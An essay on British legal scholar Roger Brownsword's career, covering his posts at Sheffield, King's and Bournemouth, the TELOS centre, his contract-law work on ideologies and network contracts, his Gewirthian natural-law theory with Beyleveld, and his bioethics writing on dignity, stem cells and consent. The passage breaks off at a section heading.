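# Roger Brownsword's career in contract law, bioethics and technology regulation

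## Posts, institutions and the course of his career

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar who holds part-time chairs at King's College London and Bournemouth University. He began as a contract lawyer and legal theorist. Genetics led him to the subject he now mostly writes about, which is how communities should govern new technologies, including AI. According to *Intellectual Property Law, Bioethics, and Technology*, Bournemouth University's notice for a February 2025 lecture by Brownsword, genetic engineering disrupted patent law in the early 1990s and started a debate about what that law should do. Some people wanted it to support useful inventions, others wanted it to set limits that no invention could cross, however useful, and patent lawyers wanted it to stay coherent and workable. Regulators of AI now face similar tensions, and Brownsword has studied these tensions across successive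 technologies.

His work on contract law also led him in the same direction. In *Teaching the law of contract in a world of new transactional technologies* (2019), he remembers a colleague who liked to tease contract teachers for asking what happens if a snail eats a letter of acceptance in a pillar box. He would once have dismissed the suggestion that contract law matters less and less to real transactions, but he took it much more seriously once machines could make and accept offers in a fraction of a second.

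### Posts

Brownsword graduated from the London School of Economics. He told Peruzzo, Vilaça and colleagues (2025), in *On Technological Innovation, Inequality, Regulations and Governance*, that students in the 1960s learned that law was separate from politics and that legal education centred on the courts, although by then most English law came from legislation. Contrary to that training, he later treated law as one instrument of policy among several.

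Brownsword took up his first academic post in 1968, according to King's College London's *Professor Roger Brownsword*, his official biography, which does not name the employer. It was very likely the University of Sheffield, since Bournemouth University lists his posts as Sheffield first and then King's. He stayed at Sheffield for roughly thirty-five years, and in that time he formed his two longest writing partnerships, with John Adams on contract and with Deryck Beyleveld on legal theory and bioethics. The earliest articles in the long publication list in Bournemouth University's *Professor Roger Brownsword* date from 1981 and 1982, and neither is about contract. The second, written with A. E. Bottoms, appeared in a criminology journal and concerns the debate over "dangerousness".

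Neither university's biography gives the year he moved to King's. He held a Leverhulme research fellowship in 2003–2004 and recalls starting to teach on the London master's programme in 2004, which suggests he moved in one of those years. He took up the Bournemouth chair about a decade later. *Prof Roger Brownsword*, a Voices from Oxford biography from shortly before 2014, lists King's, an honorary chair at Sheffield and a visiting chair at Singapore Management University, but not Bournemouth. Bournemouth appears in his author biographies by 2017. Bournemouth University's *Roger Brownsword* describes both of his current chairs as part-time.

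He has also been a visiting professor at City University in Hong Kong, and he teaches in Lisbon. He sat on the law panels for Britain's 2008 and Hong Kong's 2014 assessments of university research. His public work has included serving on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, chairing UK Biobank's ethics council and advising parliamentary committees.

### A subject without books

Brownsword told Peruzzo and colleagues that when he began teaching law and technology in London in 2004, he had only a handful of students. He said he could not recommend books because hardly any existed, and the little material relevant to his questions was online. His earlier publications support this account to some extent, since they approach the subject from two separate directions with no common name for it. In 1998 he and Beyleveld published an article on human dignity and human genetics, and a year later he and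 Geraint Howells published "When surfers start to shop", on internet commerce and contract law. In 2012 he and Morag Goodwin published the kind of textbook he had lacked, *Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century*, a volume of text and materials for students.

Brownsword had been writing about what law schools should teach since at least 1987, well before technology became part of that question. By the time of the interview, he thought the study of law, regulation and technology might take over the whole law degree, with contract and criminal law becoming parts of a larger study of governance. He offered this as a guess, and acknowledged that other people would rather teach lawyers to code. He objected to that on practical grounds, because the big issue had moved from genetics in the early 1990s to the internet, and then to neuroscience and nanotechnology, and no lawyer can be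 an expert in all of them.

### TELOS

The Centre for Technology, Ethics, Law and Society (TELOS) opened at King's in 2007 on Brownsword's initiative. Karen Yeung, an Australian-trained specialist in regulation, took a chair at King's in September 2006 to help set it up, after teaching at Oxford for ten years, according to the University of Birmingham's *Professor Karen Yeung*.

The two of them explained the three ideas behind the centre in an interview for King's College London's *Report Number 15* (2007). A law school should treat law as one regulatory instrument among several. It should study different technologies together, when many law and technology groups looked mainly at computing and communications. And it should study technology both as something to regulate and as a means of regulating, an idea that drew on the criminologists at King's. They named no British rival with the same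 remit. The most similar centre was the Tilburg Institute for Law and Technology in the Netherlands, where Brownsword was about to spend a year as visiting scholar.

They also set out five difficulties that regulators face, and these amount to a fair programme for what Brownsword wrote over the next decade:

- People disagree deeply about matters such as stem cell research, so regulators struggle to set standards that the public accepts as legitimate.
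- Rules may simply fail to work, as copyright law did against file-sharing.
- Technology outruns the rules. The example was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, already out of touch with embryology in less than twenty years.
- Countries differ, and a regulator has to respect universal values while leaving room for legitimate local difference.
- Regulators can use technology themselves, for monitoring and enforcement, at some risk to individual rights and constitutional principles.

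In 2007 the centre followed four streams of technology: biotechnology, information and communications, nanotechnology and neurotechnology. AI was not listed separately, though Brownsword and Yeung described the list as far from closed. King's College London now includes AI, robots and predictive analytics in the centre's remit, along with genetics and other technologies.

TELOS operates mainly as a network and forum. It brings together lawyers and people from other disciplines, holds events, answers questions from policy-makers and journalists, and contributes to postgraduate courses on subjects such as privacy, e-commerce and reproduction. Its members have also contributed to outside inquiries, including the Royal Society's report on machine learning. King's itself says that TELOS has been at the forefront of public policy in its area.

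Accounts differ on when Brownsword stopped directing the centre. King's College London's *School research centres celebrate milestones*, a news item on the tenth anniversary in June 2017, gives his term as 2007 to 2011. The editors' biographies in Oxford University Press's *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2017) describe him as founding director "until his retirement in 2010". The 2011 date has better support because it comes from the institution that ran the centre, in a sentence about the directorship itself, and is closer to 2012, when Yeung took over. He quite possibly retired in 2010 and continued to direct the centre for some months afterwards.

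The British government's *Professor Roger Brownsword*, a profile of him as a member of the UK National Screening Committee, wrongly describes him as the current director of TELOS. The same profile records the end of his term at UK Biobank in 2015, when Yeung had already been running TELOS for three years. The writer probably meant "founding director". Yeung stayed until the end of 2017 and moved to Birmingham in January 2018, to a post in both the law school and the school of computer science.

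### The book, the journal and the handbook

TELOS held its launch conference in April 2007, with support from the Wellcome Trust and the *Modern Law Review*. The keynote speaker was Lawrence Lessig, the American legal scholar known for arguing that computer code regulates behaviour much as law does. Brownsword and Yeung turned the papers into a book, *Regulating Technologies* (2008). Its two parts follow the third of their founding ideas. The first part covers technology as a regulatory tool, including whether rule by technology is compatible with the rule of law. The second covers technology as a regulatory target, with essays on biotechnology, computing, neurotechnology, nanotechnology and renewable energy.

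In one of the essays in *Regulating Technologies*, Serge Gutwirth, Paul De Hert and Laurence De Sutter criticise Lessig directly. On Lessig's account, a regulator has four instruments (law, social norms, markets and technology) and adjusts the mix until it produces the desired result. They replied that law has a dynamic of its own, and that regulators can propose their aims to lawyers but cannot impose them. They were prepared to let new technologies develop and to bring in the law when a problem arose. The idea they criticised, that law is one regulatory instrument among several, was also the first of the three ideas on which Brownsword and Yeung had founded TELOS. An early reviewer of the collection thought this essay the most interesting in it. The reviewer knew of few books, if any, with the same focus, and wondered whether that explained why hardly anyone else had reviewed the collection.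 This independently supports Brownsword's recollection that there were few or no books on the subject.

In 2009 Brownsword founded the journal *Law, Innovation and Technology* with Han Somsen, then director of the Tilburg institute, and the two became its general editors. Their 73-page article "Law, innovation and technology: a forum for debate" (Brownsword and Somsen, 2009) opened the first issue. The journal gave both the field and Brownsword himself a place to publish. Bournemouth's list includes twelve of his articles in it between 2009 and 2025, several of them central to his later thinking. Readers of these articles should bear in mind that he is also an editor of the journal.

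When the journal moved to a longer format, Brownsword and Somsen's *Law, Innovation and Technology: Fast Forward to 2021* identified three changes in the world around it. Technical solutions might now push both rules and human beings away from the centre of law. The pandemic had shown how vulnerable people are. And the Anthropocene, the period in which human activity alters the planet, had unsettled distinctions that lawyers once treated as fixed. These concerns seem quite different from the file-sharing and stem cell disputes of 2007.

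*The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* was the largest of these projects, at 1,358 pages. Brownsword and Yeung edited it with Eloise Scotford, an environmental lawyer who had joined King's in 2010 and moved to University College London in 2017. Work on the book was just starting when Voices from Oxford wrote its biography of Brownsword, so it took at least three years. The opening parts place the field within existing scholarship and examine the values that technology calls into question. The later parts cover how law responds to new technologies, how regulators respond, and what happens in six policy areas ranging from medicine to energy. The part on regulators is divided into "Regulating new technologies" and "Technology as regulation", the same division as in the 2008 book.

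TELOS launched the *Handbook* at its tenth anniversary conference in June 2017, a few weeks before publication. Yeung told King's College London that it marked a "coming of age" for a subject previously confined to the "ghettoised margins" of legal scholarship. As an editor of the book, she could be expected to take that view, but the subject's position has changed since 2004. Brownsword now hears almost daily from students, many of them in China, who want to write doctorates on law, regulation and technology.

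He has since written a history of the field, *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology*, which divides it into phases. The first covers the years when genetics and the internet first caught lawyers' attention, and the last covers a turn from law to governance in general. He started working in the field during that first phase, so the book is partly a history of his own career. It comes from a productive late period. King's College London lists nine books he published without a co-author or co-editor from 2019 to 2026, all after his formal retirement.

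The table lists his main posts and books, and follows King's where sources differ. Publishers often print the following year's date on books released in the autumn. *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology*, for example, has a 2027 copyright date, but King's dates it to October 2026.

| Date | Posts and projects | Principal books |
|---|---|---|
| 1968 | First academic post, very probably at Sheffield | |
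| 1986 | | *Law as a Moral Judgment* (with Beyleveld) |
| 2001 | | *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (with Beyleveld) |
| 2003–2004 | Leverhulme fellowship; move to King's at about this time | |
| 2006 | | *Contract Law: Themes for the Twenty-First Century* (new edition) |
| 2007 | Founding director of TELOS, probably until 2011 | *Consent in the Law* (with Beyleveld) |
| 2008 | | *Rights, Regulation and the Technological Revolution*; *Regulating Technologies* (co-editor, with Yeung) |
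| 2009 | Founding general editor, with Somsen, of *Law, Innovation and Technology* | |
| 2012 | | *Law and the Technologies of the Twenty-First Century* (with Goodwin) |
| By 2017 | Part-time chair at Bournemouth | *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation and Technology* (co-editor, with Scotford and Yeung) |
| 2019 | | *Law, Technology and Society* |
| 2020 | | *Law 3.0* |
| 2022 | | *Rethinking Law, Regulation and Technology*; *Technology, Governance and Respect for the Law* |
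| 2024 | | *Technology, Humans, and Discontent with Law*; *The Future of Governance* |
| 2025 | | *Law, Technology and Governance*; *Law in a Technological Context* |
| 2026 | | *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology* |

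## Contract law and legal theory at Sheffield

Brownsword wrote about contract law with John Adams, who was at the University of Kent in 1987. They had been writing together since at least 1982, when they published an article on indemnity clauses. Brownsword and Deryck Beyleveld, a senior lecturer in criminology and socio-legal studies at Sheffield, wrote about what makes something law. In his work with both men, Brownsword doubted that legal rules alone could settle a matter.

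### The ideologies of contract

Students learn contract law as a set of rules on topics such as offer, acceptance and mistake, then find that these rules hardly explain the results judges reach when applying them. Adams and Brownsword (1987), in *The ideologies of contract*, compared lawyers who stay within this "black-letter" approach to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see shadows on the wall but cannot interpret them. They proposed to explain decisions by the judges' ideologies, the values and assumptions that a judge may never state and may not have thought through.

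Some judges are formalists, who apply the rules as they stand and accept the result. Others are realists, who decide which result is right and use the rules to reach it. Realists disagree about which results are right, and Adams and Brownsword traced this disagreement to two ideologies. Market-individualism holds that contract law exists to support trade, so its rules should be clear, bargains should be secure, and people should be held to terms they freely accept, even hard ones. Consumer-welfarism holds that contract law should make dealings fair and reasonable, which means protecting consumers and other weak parties from exploitation, even if this makes the law somewhat less certain.

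*Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a buyer wanted old oats and got new ones, illustrates market-individualism. The law distinguishes a buyer who misunderstands what the seller is offering from one who misjudges the oats, and Adams and Brownsword thought this distinction depended on a market-individualist axiom. *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975) is closer to consumer-welfarism. The Court of Appeal released an elderly farmer from a charge he had given the bank over his farm to support his son's business. Adams and Brownsword stressed that they were defining these terms for their own purposes. Market-individualism, for example, differs from the economic theory of law associated with the American judge Richard Posner, which aims to maximise welfare.

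The scheme can be criticised as circular, because a reader usually has to infer a judge's ideology from the decisions that the ideology is meant to explain. It is more convincing where judges reach different conclusions on the same facts. In *Photo Production v Securicor* (1980), a security guard started a fire that destroyed the factory he was guarding. The Court of Appeal, led by Lord Denning, refused to let the guard's employer rely on a clause excluding its liability. The House of Lords upheld the clause, reasoning that two businesses could decide for themselves who should insure against fire. Adams and Brownsword developed the scheme further in *Understanding Contract Law*, an introductory book they also published in 1987. A later edition appeared in 2004.

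### Privity and network contracts

Adams and Brownsword also discussed *The Eurymedon* (1975), which shows what they disliked about privity of contract, the rule that only the parties to a contract can enforce it or be bound by it. Stevedores damaged a drilling machine while unloading it from a ship. The contract of carriage protected the shipping line and anyone it employed against claims, but the stevedores were not parties to that contract. Three of the five judges protected them anyway by finding a separate contract between the stevedores and the shipper, who had never dealt with each other directly.

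In 1990 Adams and Brownsword proposed that the law should instead recognise when contracts belong together. Brownsword restated the idea in *Zum Konzept des Netzwerks im englischen Vertragsrecht*, a 2006 article in German. Under their proposal, contracts form a network when they share an overall purpose, such as a single building project. There is usually a main contract, and the others connect to it directly or indirectly. The parties may opt out of the network rules, and parties to unconnected contracts may opt in. Brownsword acknowledged that the idea was not wholly new, since French courts had already developed a similar doctrine of "groups of contracts".

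Suppose a customer (called the employer in building contracts) hires a main contractor to extend a factory, and the main contractor hires a subcontractor for the electrical work. The main contract limits the liability of the main contractor and all subcontractors to £100,000. Careless wiring then starts a fire that destroys £400,000 worth of the employer's machinery.

Under strict privity, the employer can sue the main contractor in contract, but only for £100,000. The main contractor can sue the subcontractor. The employer and the subcontractor have no contract with each other, so neither can sue the other in contract, even if the subcontractor has not been paid. But the employer can sue the subcontractor for negligence. Because the subcontractor is not a party to the main contract, it cannot rely on the limit, and the employer recovers the full £400,000 despite having agreed to the limit.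 Privity can also hurt the employer. If the wiring is merely defective and needs replacing, the loss is purely financial, and since *Murphy v Brentwood* (1991) the law of negligence has rarely covered such losses. If the main contractor is also insolvent, the employer may have nobody worth suing.

If the contracts count as a network, the employer can sue the subcontractor directly in contract, and the subcontractor can rely on the limit. Both results fit what the three firms probably expected when they priced and insured the job.

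Parliament relaxed privity in the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 but did not adopt the network idea. There is little evidence that Adams and Brownsword influenced the reform. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, cited their 1990 article in its 1991 consultation paper, *Privity of Contract*, but only in a footnote listing many writers on the subject. Beyleveld, Adams and Brownsword (1997), in a work also titled *Privity of Contract*, criticised the Commission's final 1996 proposals from a network point of view.

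The Act lets a third party enforce a contract term if the contract says so. A third party can also enforce a term that is meant to benefit them, unless the parties did not intend them to be able to enforce it. This helps people like the claimant in *Tweddle v Atkinson* (1861), a bridegroom who could not enforce an agreement between his father and his father-in-law to pay him money. The Act also lets third parties rely on limits of liability intended to protect them, so the subcontractor in the factory example could now use the £100,000 limit. Two parties still cannot impose obligations on a third party by contract.

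Brownsword thought the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 left the building cases only half solved. The employer can still argue under the Act that the limit on liability is unreasonable. Courts judge this by what the parties knew or contemplated when they made the contract, including who had the stronger bargaining position. This works when the employer sues the main contractor, but it is unclear whose dealings matter when the employer sues the subcontractor. An employer with more power over the subcontractor than over the main contractor will say that it would never have given the subcontractor so generous a limit. One with less power will say that the subcontractor is benefiting from the employer's concessions without having made any itself. Brownsword saw that these arguments are hard to reconcile, but he thought a legitimate complaint lay behind them.

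He also gave a consumer example, in which a dry cleaner offers a customer a large discount in return for a tighter limit on liability, then sends the clothes to a subcontractor, who ruins them. The customer may accept that the limit protects the cleaner, who gave the discount, but object to it protecting the subcontractor.

A court that treated the contracts as a network could look at the whole project, which is closer to how the parties did business. The rules for networks would still have to address how to weigh three conflicting bargaining positions.

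Brownsword also considered two justifications for applying network rules. The first, which he associated with Locke, is that the parties chose them. He thought a network chosen by its members was an ideal example of contractual obligation. This justification covers only those who agreed, so the subcontractor has to sign up too. The second, which he associated with Hobbes, is that the rules are good ones, whether or not anyone chose them. He thought this suited mass consumer transactions better, since most consumers have no idea that they could opt out of contract law. In his view, rules justified this way look like contract but belong to another part of the law.

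His sole-authored book, *Contract Law: Themes for the Twenty-First Century*, was first published in 2000 and covers, among other subjects, the conflict between privity and negligence. Brownsword continued to develop the network idea after the 1999 Act. In *Contract in a networked world*, he argued that contract law should provide expressly for contracts with network effects, and he linked the question to the growth of e-commerce. Storme took up the same problem in *A Civilian Perspective on Network Contracts and Privity*, which contributes to the debate on privity in the sharing economy by comparing how continental European legal systems deal with chains of contracts.

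### The argument of *Law as a Moral Judgment*

Beyleveld also worked on privity, and Bournemouth University lists a 1991 article on it by him and Brownsword. But their main shared interest was the American philosopher Alan Gewirth, whose *Reason and Morality* (1978) tried to prove a supreme moral principle from the mere fact that people act. Beyleveld came across Gewirth's work in the early 1980s and, in his own words, built his academic career around it. He and Brownsword applied it to law in *Law as a Moral Judgment* (1986). They rejected legal positivism, the view that a rule can be valid law whatever its moral merit, in favour of natural law, the view that law has a necessary moral element.

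Gewirth asks what an agent, a being that acts for purposes it has chosen, must accept in order to understand itself as an agent. He called such commitments "dialectically necessary". The first six steps below condense the eleven-step version of his argument in Capps and Pattinson's *The Past, Present and Future of Ethical Rationalism*. The seventh is Beyleveld and Brownsword's application of the argument to law.

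1. An agent acts for a purpose that she has chosen, so she must regard that purpose as good, at least in the sense of worth pursuing.
2. Whatever her purposes are, she needs certain things in order to act at all, or to act with any success. They come under the headings of freedom and well-being, and they include life, mental equilibrium and accurate information.
3. She must therefore accept that she ought to defend these conditions, unless she is willing to let her capacity to act suffer.
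4. She must then hold that other agents ought not to take them away against her will, and ought to help her when she cannot secure them by her own efforts. In other words, she must claim a right to them.
5. She must claim this right simply because she is an agent. If she based it on some special quality, such as intelligence, she would have to admit that without that quality she would have no right, which contradicts the fourth step.
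6. Other agents are agents as well, so she must accept that they have the same rights. This is the Principle of Generic Consistency: act in accord with the rights of all agents, yourself included, to freedom and well-being.
7. Law is the enterprise of governing conduct by rules, a description that Beyleveld and Brownsword took from the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller. No agent can coherently accept an obligation that conflicts with the principle, so a rule that conflicts with it is not law.

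The principle also ranks rights by how badly an agent needs what they protect. The right to life comes before the right to keep what one already has, which comes before the right to improve one's position. The duty to help others stops when helping would require an agent to give up something comparable.

### From need to right

The most important objection is to the fourth step. People need freedom and well-being and will object if someone takes them away, but it does not obviously follow that others have a duty not to. A striker needs the goalkeeper to miss the ball, but the goalkeeper has no duty to miss it. The British philosopher Bernard Williams published an influential version of the objection in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*. If my claim rests on my own need, I have a reason to protect my own agency, but I have a reason to protect yours only if I happen to need it.

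In *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, Beyleveld replied that critics mistake where the argument starts. An agent must claim rights because she understands what it is to be an agent, which requires her to accept that she ought either to pursue the necessary means to her purposes or to give the purposes up. The same is true of every other agent. Her needs determine only what she must claim rights to. Beyleveld admitted that he could have explained this better in his book on the argument, since Gewirth's use of "prudential" in two senses had confused many readers.

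Beyleveld had three arguments for an agent's move from "I ought to defend these things" to "I have a right to them". The simplest is that she cannot do what she ought to do if others interfere, so consistency requires her to claim a right against interference. A related argument is that she must oppose interference against her will, and only a claim of right commits her to that attitude. In the third, he supposed that she had to treat everyone's necessary commitments impartially. She would then have to accept that others have rights, which he thought could follow only if her original claim had been a claim of right.

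The first two arguments do not really address the goalkeeper example. The striker can wholeheartedly oppose the save without thinking that the goalkeeper is wronging him. Scoring is one purpose among many, while freedom and well-being matter to nearly all purposes. That makes the need for them far more serious, but it does not show why the need binds anyone else. The third argument introduces impartiality, which is just what someone like Williams would want Beyleveld to justify.

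Other philosophers have objected to different steps. Kenneth Westphal, who is broadly sympathetic, accepted Beyleveld's answer to the egoist but thought that extending the rights to everyone required another kind of argument. David Enoch asked why anyone should care what being an agent commits them to. Beyleveld replied that the question is incoherent, because anyone who asks it is already talking about their own motives for action, and so speaking as an agent.

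Beyleveld (1991) had already classified and answered the published criticisms in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality*, though according to the book's own summary, Gewirth's principle had "yet to gain full acceptance". He also developed a less ambitious argument, that anyone who believes all agents deserve equal concern and respect must accept that agents have equal rights to whatever they need in order to act. This argument will not persuade someone who rejects morality altogether, but it is much easier to defend. It may be enough for legal purposes, since a legal system that recognises human rights has already accepted the premise.

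### The dispute with the positivists

Positivists also objected that lawyers routinely speak of bad laws, and that a theory on which an immoral rule is not law seems to deny something obvious. Some added that such a theory was dangerous because its followers would have to either disobey every rule they thought immoral or assume that whatever the government called law must be moral.

In *The Practical Difference between Natural-Law Theory and Legal Positivism*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (1985) set out their own view that a rule is fully valid law only if it is not immoral, officials administer it in a morally legitimate way and it comes from a morally legitimate source. They ask only that a rule not be immoral because a society needs many rules on matters that morality leaves open, such as which side of the road to drive on. When a rule meets all three conditions, the authorities have a moral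 right to enforce it and people have a moral obligation to obey it.

People may still be obliged to do what a rule requires when the rule fails the test. A tyrant's ban on killing is not valid law on this theory, but killing is still wrong. If a regime decreed that it would execute the families of men with long hair, the decree would be invalid, but a long-haired man ought to get his hair cut to protect his family. Beyleveld and Brownsword thought that critics such as Neil MacCormick had made an elementary logical error in assuming that, because validity implies an obligation to obey, invalidity implies that there is none.

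The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin warned that because people disagree about morality, a moral test for law would invite anarchy. Beyleveld and Brownsword replied that reasonable people would agree in advance to accept controversial decisions made in good faith, as long as debate remained open. A citizen may therefore have to comply with a rule that later turns out not to have been law. This answer is sensible, but it makes the theory less distinctive in practice, since its followers will often behave just as a conscientious positivist would.

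They also answered H. L. A. Hart, the leading English positivist of the period. Hart said that natural lawyers would have to leave wicked rules to some other discipline, and that they made hard cases look too simple. Beyleveld and Brownsword saw no reason why a moral theory of law should stop studying immoral rules. Their example of a hard case was a war crimes trial in which the defendant pleads both that his acts were legal and that he would have been killed if he had refused. A court could reject the first defence and still accept the second.

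Beyleveld and Brownsword denied that positivists and natural lawyers disagree only about the word "law", with a positivist calling something an immoral law and a natural lawyer calling it an immoral rule that somebody claims is law. They argued that an observer cannot identify a law from a purely physical description, just as such a description cannot show whether people are playing cricket or performing a ceremony to bring rain. Positivists would agree, but they hold that the further concepts the observer needs are morally neutral. Beyleveld and Brownsword held that these concepts are not neutral, because law gives people reasons for action, and reasons for action already involve morality. They did not prove this in their 1985 article, where they accepted that a natural-law theory could in principle adopt any ethics. Gewirth's argument was meant to supply the proof in their book a year later,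 so their answer to positivism is only as strong as that argument's disputed step from need to right.

Beyleveld and Brownsword returned to the subject in 1989 in *Normative positivism*, where they called the "middle-way" of their subtitle a mirage. The middle way was very probably the idea that law creates real obligations even though its validity does not depend on morality. In his later retrospective, Beyleveld argued that this is impossible because an obligation that exists only from one person's point of view binds nobody else. Hitler's belief that people ought to exterminate the Jews, for example, gave no one any reason to do so.

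Shiner (1988), reviewing *Law as a Moral Judgment*, doubted that there was a neutral standpoint for deciding between the two theories and thought the book took on too many opponents. Positivism remained more popular among English-speaking legal philosophers, but the argument attracted followers. Beyleveld himself wrote an encyclopedia entry on the "Sheffield Natural Law School". He moved to Durham University in 2006 and, according to the university, published another attack on positivist accounts of obligation in 2024. Jowitt, in a Durham doctoral thesis, drew on Gewirth to argue against more recent positivists such as Scott Shapiro.

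### The conditions of agency

Brownsword's later work draws on this theory's idea that law must protect the conditions people need to act at all. That idea underlies his books with Beyleveld on dignity and consent, and he later developed a related one in his writing on the commons. The theory also gave him a way to approach cases where it is unclear whether a being is an agent. Nobody can be certain that another being is one, and Beyleveld and Shaun Pattinson argued that anyone who appears to be an agent should have an agent's rights, because wrongly denying those rights is worse than wrongly granting them. They added that people have duties to protect beings that seem to be only partly agents.

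The 1986 book defined law as governing conduct by rules and did not address technology that controls conduct without giving anyone a rule to follow, such as a digital lock that prevents copying. According to Capps and Pattinson, Brownsword returned to the book's argument about thirty years later and concluded that Gewirth's principle still applies, because people choose to install such controls and have to justify that choice. He worried that the controls could damage the conditions for autonomy and moral community, even when they worked well. Beyleveld agreed that children who grew up surrounded by them might lose the ability to think about how they behave, though he thought it difficult to say when that would happen. He was more worried that a small elite would control the technology.

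## Bioethics in his writing and public service

Brownsword came to bioethics through patent law. In the 1980s Harvard University applied to the European Patent Office for a patent on a mouse that its scientists had genetically modified to develop cancer, which made it useful for research. The European Patent Convention bars patents on inventions whose use would be contrary to morality, so the examiners weighed the suffering of the mice and the possible risk to the environment against the benefit to medicine. They granted the patent in 1992.

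Beyleveld and Brownsword discussed the case in *Mice, Morality and Patents* (1993). They wanted patent law to base its morality on human rights rather than on a utilitarian weighing of harms against benefits. They returned to the subject in "Patenting Human Genes: Legality, Morality, and Human Rights" (1998) and in articles on the morality clauses of the European Union's 1998 directive on biotechnological inventions. Brownsword is still critical of the patent system. He told Peruzzo and colleagues that intellectual property law generally puts private interests ahead of the public interest.

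According to Durham University, Beyleveld founded the Sheffield Institute of Biotechnological Law and Ethics in 1994 and directed it until he left for Durham. He was also vice-chair of one or other of two research ethics committees from 1992 to 2005, so he was reviewing medical research while he and Brownsword were writing their main books on bioethics.

### Two ideas of dignity

In *Human Dignity in Bioethics and Biolaw* (2001), Beyleveld and Brownsword argued that lawyers were using "human dignity" for two ideas that often conflict. Dignity as empowerment grounds a person's right to choose, so respecting people's dignity means letting them run their own lives and helping them to do so. This idea lies behind the human rights declarations that followed the Second World War. Dignity as constraint limits what people may choose. It became more prominent in the 1990s as governments agreed rules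 for biomedicine. The Council of Europe's 1997 biomedicine convention, for example, prohibits financial gain from the human body and its parts, even if the seller is willing.

In a French case from 1995, the two ideas led to opposite conclusions. The mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge had banned a nightclub entertainment in which customers threw a man with dwarfism, Manuel Wackenheim, onto a mattress. Wackenheim had agreed to it, wore protective clothing and wanted to keep the job. He complained that the ban violated his dignity by taking away his work. France's highest administrative court upheld the ban, holding that the entertainment violated human dignity regardless of his own view.

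Beyleveld and Brownsword sided with empowerment. Following Gewirth, they based rights on agency, and an agent can normally give up the protection of a right that exists for her own benefit. Other people's rights still limit what she may do. They also treated dignity as a virtue, a way of facing human vulnerability and death, but they did not think the law should force people to be dignified. Their preference for empowerment is easier to accept than the theory behind it, since many people who don't know Gewirth's work think that Wackenheim should have kept his job.

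### Stem cells and the three ethics

Brownsword later added utilitarianism to this contrast and described bioethics as a dispute between three ethics. Utilitarians want to produce the most benefit and the least distress. Supporters of human rights object to acts that violate someone's rights, but usually not if that person has consented. Dignitarians hold that some acts violate human dignity even if they do a great deal of good and everyone involved consents. Brownsword called this group the "dignitarian alliance" because its members include Catholics, followers of Kant and communitarians, who reach similar conclusions for different reasons. He used the phrase in the title of his 2003 article in the *Notre Dame Journal of Law, Ethics & Public Policy*'s *Symposium on Bioethics*.

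That article was about stem cell research. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body, so they could help treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. Scientists usually destroy an embryo about five days old to obtain them. British law has allowed research on embryos up to fourteen days old since 1990, and in 2001 Parliament widened the permitted purposes to include the study of serious disease.

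A utilitarian will probably support the research, because a five-day-old embryo has no nervous system and cannot suffer, while patients could benefit greatly. But that support depends on the facts, and it could change if adult stem cells worked just as well or if the research distressed a large part of the public.

Someone who starts from human rights has to ask who holds them. The couple who provided the embryo have rights, so scientists need their consent. It is much harder to decide whether the embryo has rights too. In Beyleveld and Brownsword's theory, full rights belong to agents, and a five-day-old embryo shows no sign of being one. Beyleveld's argument for caution in uncertain cases still gives the embryo some protection, so scientists should have a serious reason for destroying it, such as developing a treatment for Parkinson's disease. But someone else who believes in human rights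 could think that embryos have a right to life and conclude that scientists should not destroy them even for that purpose.

For a dignitarian, the research uses a human life as raw material. The patients' needs do not justify this, and neither does the couple's consent, because the embryo is not theirs to give away. A dignitarian would also reject a fourteen-day limit as a compromise, because scientists would still destroy embryos before that point.

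In *Human Dignity, Ethical Pluralism, and the Regulation of Modern Biotechnologies*, Brownsword (2009) argued that having three ethics in play makes it hard to agree on limits to biotechnology, and that nothing guarantees that human rights will prevail. His own preference is clear enough, but he acknowledged that not everyone shared it.

Dignitarians have a good reply to the charge that they simply want to restrict other people's choices. We need to know who counts as a person before asking what people may choose, and an ethic of choice tends to assume that this is easy. Newborn babies and people with very advanced dementia do not act for purposes they have chosen, yet almost everyone thinks it would be wrong to use them for research. *Denying Intrinsic Human Dignity in Bioethics*, published in First Things, argued that human worth rests on human nature, so people have it even if they have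 lost the relevant abilities or not yet developed them. Daniel Sulmasy took a similar position in an essay for the President's Council on Bioethics' *Human Dignity and Bioethics*. He distinguished the dignity that people confer on one another, the dignity of a flourishing life, and the intrinsic dignity that people have because they are human, which he considered the most fundamental. Guyette (2013), in *Thomas Aquinas and Recent Questions about Human Dignity*, added that we first discover other people's dignity in family life, and that autonomy cannot replace it.

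Beyleveld and Brownsword can argue that we should protect babies because we cannot rule out that they are agents. That gives the right result, but it seems an odd reason not to harm a baby. The dignitarian reply is less convincing for embryos. A five-day-old embryo can still divide into identical twins, so it is not obviously one particular human being already. The Linacre Centre, a Catholic bioethics institute, thought this problem important enough to address separately in *A Submission to The House of Lords Select Committee*.

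### What consent can do

In *Consent in the Law* (2007), Beyleveld and Brownsword argued that consent is a procedural justification. For example, a patient who agreed to an operation cannot complain that the surgeon performed it, but her agreement does not show that the operation was a good idea. For her consent to be adequate, she must have the capacity to decide, must choose freely and with enough information, and must communicate her choice clearly. The surgeon must also do only what she agreed to.

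They identified two common mistakes about consent. One is to assume that anything done without it is wrong, although a surgeon who saves an unconscious patient has probably done nothing wrong. The other is to assume that consent makes an act right. If a man agrees to publish his genome, his sister may still object that he has revealed a good deal about hers.

In *Rights, responsibility and stewardship*, Brownsword described the opposite pressure, from people who put the good of the community first. They are most willing to do without consent when they think nobody's important interests are at stake, as when researchers want to use tissue left over from surgery. He thought the individual's right to refuse had become almost axiomatic in modern bioethics, and regulators have to balance the two positions.

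### Parliament and the Nuffield Council

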